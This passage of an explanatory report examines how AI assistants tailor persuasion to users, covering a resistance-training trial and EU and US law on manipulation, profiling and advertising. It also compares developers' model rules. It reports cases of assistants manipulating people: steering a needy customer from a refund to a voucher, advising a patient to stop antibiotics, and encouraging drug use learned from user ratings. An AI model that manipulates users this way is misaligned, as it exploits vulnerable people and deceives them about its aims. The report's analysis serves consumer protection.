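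Few users are likely to change a default for that. Critics have raised the same objection to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would let adults switch off features that encourage excessive use, such as streaks and simulated relationships. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal leaves too much to users. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the MEP Kathleen Van Brempt similarly objects to hiding an off switch in the settings, and her group wants addictive features to stay off until users consent to them.

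### Training people to resist

Developers could also prepare users instead of changing the assistant. Fan and colleagues tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose replies that would earn a reward. Some examples deal with manipulation and personalised persuasion. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

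Each of the 274 participants then met one of three AI agents, all of which adapted to the participant's demographics. One agent asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped choose a hotel while promoting a "featured" option.

| Agent | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
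| Money without a cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjustment for people's background, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = 0.045). The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 65%, so the effect could be very small. No effect within a single scenario was significant, which is unsurprising because, by the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a 15-point difference takes about 350 people, and only 92 met the hotel agent.

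It is also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. It raised people's self-rated knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who was persuaded. People who took the tutorial were not significantly more confident that they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions. The examples of manipulation may simply have forewarned them. The trial involved no real money, and it can't show whether the effect lasts because the agents appeared soon after the tutorial.

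The estimates also suggest less giving to charity, which illustrates a general difficulty with resistance training. For example, a patient who has learned to distrust an assistant's recommendations may reject a good one. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future training should help people distinguish malicious persuasion from well-meant persuasion.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

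Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act concern manipulation. They have applied since February 2025, when the Commission also published guidelines on them (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, all of which have to hold. For Article 5(1)(a), they are:

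- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

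Under the guidelines, there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Article 5(1)(b) has the same structure, but applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than systems that use a manipulative technique.

To test these conditions, the table applies Article 5(1)(b) to two of the replies that Jiang and colleagues collected, assuming that real customers had received them. One reply steered a customer who was short of money from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher, and the other told a waiter to stop his antibiotics early.

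| Condition | Voucher | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes, for both the developer and the operator | Yes |
| Exploits a listed vulnerability | Probably, if the money trouble is serious | Probably |
| Materially distorts behaviour | If customers would otherwise have taken the refund | If patients would otherwise have finished the course |
| Significant harm | Doubtful for a single loss of $270 | Likely, if the infection could return |

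The guidelines' example of economic exploitation is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. A temporary situation, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can also count. The assessment of harm under the guidelines includes its severity, scale and duration, and how vulnerable the people are. An airline that cost thousands of poor customers $270 each would therefore face more legal risk than the single case suggests.

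An assistant that exploits a customer's anxiety falls outside Article 5(1)(b) unless the anxiety amounts to a disability. The same is true of loneliness, which the guidelines treat as something anyone may experience. Article 5(1)(a) can still apply, because it is not limited to listed groups, but a regulator has to show that the technique was manipulative. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Under the guidelines, an emotional appeal is not banned if it is transparent and accurate. "90% survive" is accurate, but the patient cannot see that the assistant chose it for its effect, and it is unclear how much transparency the guidelines call for.

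A company can breach the ban without intending harm, despite the word "purposefully". The Forum reports that the ban covers a system that manipulates people without anyone planning it, unless the result is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. A therapy chatbot that learned from user ratings to encourage drug use could therefore breach it. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover development, including such training, before a system reaches the market.

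The condition about distorted behaviour amounts to a claim about individual treatment effects, which nobody can observe. EU consumer law avoids this problem because its test is whether a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the AI Act is similar. But the Forum points out that the average consumer is a poor standard when a system writes a different message for each person.

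### Rules on data, advertising and selling

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or behaviour. A susceptibility model that predicts a known user's responses clearly fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling but requires a legal basis and fair processing, and regulators have treated designs as unfair when they nudge people into giving up their data. Its strictest rules cover a short list of sensitive types of data.

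| EU rule | What it restricts | Why the airline's assistant could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Use of data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and other listed subjects, except on limited grounds such as explicit consent | Money trouble is not on the list |
| GDPR, Article 21 | Profiling for direct marketing once a person objects | The customer has to know about the profiling |
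| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms' interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | It is not an online platform |
| DSA, Articles 26 and 28 | Advertising on online platforms based on sensitive data, or on profiling of minors | It is not an online platform, and the data is not sensitive |
| Political advertising regulation, Article 18 | Targeting online political advertising with personal data, unless the person supplied the data and explicitly agreed to this use | A voucher is not political |

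These rules protect information about distress better than information about poverty, because a message about depression reveals something about health. The protection depends on what the data reveals, not on how the system uses it. A manipulator would want to know that a user "responds well to scarcity", but that label doesn't get the same protection because it reveals nothing about health or religion.

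The political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, forbids profiling with sensitive data even if the user agrees. It covers messages from political actors and paid messages designed to influence a vote, so it normally doesn't cover the answers of an assistant that has learned from user ratings to agree with each person's politics.

Ordinary consumer law comes closer to covering the sales assistant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits aggressive selling. One factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This covers both poverty and distress, and it isn't limited to a list of vulnerable groups. But the airline could argue that none of its staff knew what the customer had typed, and whether the assistant's "knowledge" counts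 as the company's is open to dispute.

Enforcement is difficult even under rules that plainly apply. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) found that the DSA had not yet made clear how effectively large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users. Investigators of an AI assistant would also have to link a harmful reply to the operator's instructions, which they often cannot do from transcripts alone.

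### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

While preparing the Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission considered a ban that might have closed part of this gap. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's concerns when it consulted on the law in 2025 included advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". The Commission's impact assessment preferred an option with a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal of 11 November does not include the ban.

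Article 12 covers advertising based on sensitive data or aimed at minors. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the DSA already bans both on online platforms and that the proposal would extend the bans to all websites and apps. Article 13 would ban personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out, which protects privacy but also gives them a reason not to check.

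The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers, whatever kind of business runs them. It is unclear whether a sentence written by a chatbot is part of an "interface". Current law judges a practice from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group if the trader could have foreseen that it would mainly affect people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would include vulnerability due to personal circumstances, which could cover a customer who is short of money.

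Under the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers would have to disclose any payment for proposing a contract and any conflict of interest, and obtain the consumer's confirmation. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), this would apply even if the consumer had let the agent buy without asking. The rule would reveal some hidden commercial goals, but it would not cover assistants that only give advice. Financial services are also exempt, although people with money trouble are particularly likely to need advice about a loan. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

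In early December 2026 none of this was law. Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after they entered into force.

### Law in the United States

Congress has not passed a counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An airline could argue that its customer was free to ask for the refund. The case for deception would be stronger if the assistant had presented itself as impartial while pursuing a sales goal.

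Some states have gone further on narrow subjects. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems that someone intentionally builds or deploys to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It would not cover the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use, unless someone had intended it to do so. A 2025 Utah law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a person types to decide which products to advertise to them or how to present the advertisements. The Utah law requires no proof of intent or harm and covers what people type about money trouble as well as illness, but it applies only to advertising in this one kind of chatbot.

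### What developers tell their models

Developers train the models that operators use, so they can act before a regulator has to prove anything. OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) and Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) describe how each company wants its models to behave. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) is instead meant to identify capabilities that could cause severe harm and decide what precautions they require. The table describes these versions.

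| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or omission | The model must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason | Sets a threshold for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm |
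| Tailoring | Bars political content that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups | Allows compassionate framing, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant | No rule for ordinary answers |
| Operators' instructions | Operators may set a perspective, but may not use the model to manipulate users or hide critical information | Operators may restrict the model's help, but may not turn it against users' interests | No rule for ordinary answers |

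Anthropic's constitution also contains a version of the disclosure test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test covers wording such as "90% survive" when the model chooses it to get agreement, but only if the model can tell that this is its reason. A model may be unable to detect a preference that training has built in. The model that Williams and colleagues trained usually explained its harmful encouragement as good for the user.

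Operators' instructions are easier to recognise, and rules against following some of them seem to work in some models, such as GPT-6.1-sol in Jiang and colleagues' tests. But the e-book chatbots, which included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, promoted sponsored books when told to. Those books were no worse than the others, so a model could reasonably have concluded that promoting them harmed no one. A rule against acting "against users' interests" leaves the model to judge those interests, usually from a few sentences.

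The companies also set terms for operators. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits targeting voters with its models, and OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to exploit people's vulnerabilities. These terms cover the operator's purpose, which a model may not be able to detect. They do little about an assistant that learned to exploit people without being instructed to.

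Google DeepMind's threshold is meant for far greater dangers than an assistant that talks one customer out of a refund. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks in April 2025 and left it to the Model Spec and usage policies.

Tests before release can also give misleading results. In Fan and colleagues' trial, the agent that asked for money without a cause came from an OpenAI test whose target was another language model. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% with GPT-4o. In the trial, 32.4% of the people who had watched only the history video agreed to pay. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to measure manipulation on people.

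### Advertising and chat data

A company's business model affects what it gains from knowing its users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, with principles that address several of the problems in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Under these principles, advertisements are labelled and kept separate from answers, and advertisers cannot influence answers or read conversations. Users can turn off personalised advertising and clear the data used for it. OpenAI also said it would not show advertisements to users under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

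These principles separate the advertisement from the answer, but both can draw on the same conversation. If personalisation is on, a user who mentions being short of money might still see an offer of credit at that moment, because debt is not obviously a sensitive subject. Users can't see the details that determine whether the system treats it as one.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising, including sponsored links and paid product placement. This removes one incentive to steer users, but it does not stop an operator from building a sales assistant on Claude, and a subscription business still benefits when users approve of what they read.

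Meta has gone furthest in connecting chats to advertising. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertising in most countries. It excludes the usual sensitive categories, such as religion, health and political views, but these don't include money trouble or loneliness.

Chats can also become training data. OpenAI uses conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked its consumer users for permission to do the same, and it keeps the chats for up to five years if they agree. Opting out keeps a person's future chats out of training, but it does not protect them from what a model has already learned about similar people. For example, an assistant could exploit an anxious user who has never shared a conversation, because it learned from other people's ratings how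 anxious users respond.

### A susceptibility model that no rule names

Suppose the clinic trains its assistant to increase bookings, and the assistant learns to write "90% survive" to frightened patients and to give both figures to calm ones. Nobody at the clinic planned this, so rules that require intent, such as the Texas law, do not apply. The clinic stores no profile, so patients have nothing to view or delete. The GDPR restricts how the clinic uses patients' messages because they concern health, but a patient who explicitly agreed to the use of health data "to improve the service" may have lifted that restriction. If the same assistant sold flights to customers short of money, their messages would not fall into a sensitive category.

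Article 5 of the AI Act applies only where there is significant harm, although it does not require intent. A patient who has a reasonable operation after reading an accurate figure may not have suffered such harm. The Model Spec and the constitution come closest to covering this case, since both restrict influence whether or not it causes serious harm. However, they are the hardest for an outsider to enforce, and they rely on the model to detect its own influence on the user.

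Utah's law restricts what a system can use a conversation for without listing sensitive subjects or requiring proof of intent. A wider rule of this kind could require operators to reverse their commercial interest in a test and show that their assistant's wording stays the same. Operators can run this test far more easily than an outside auditor can.
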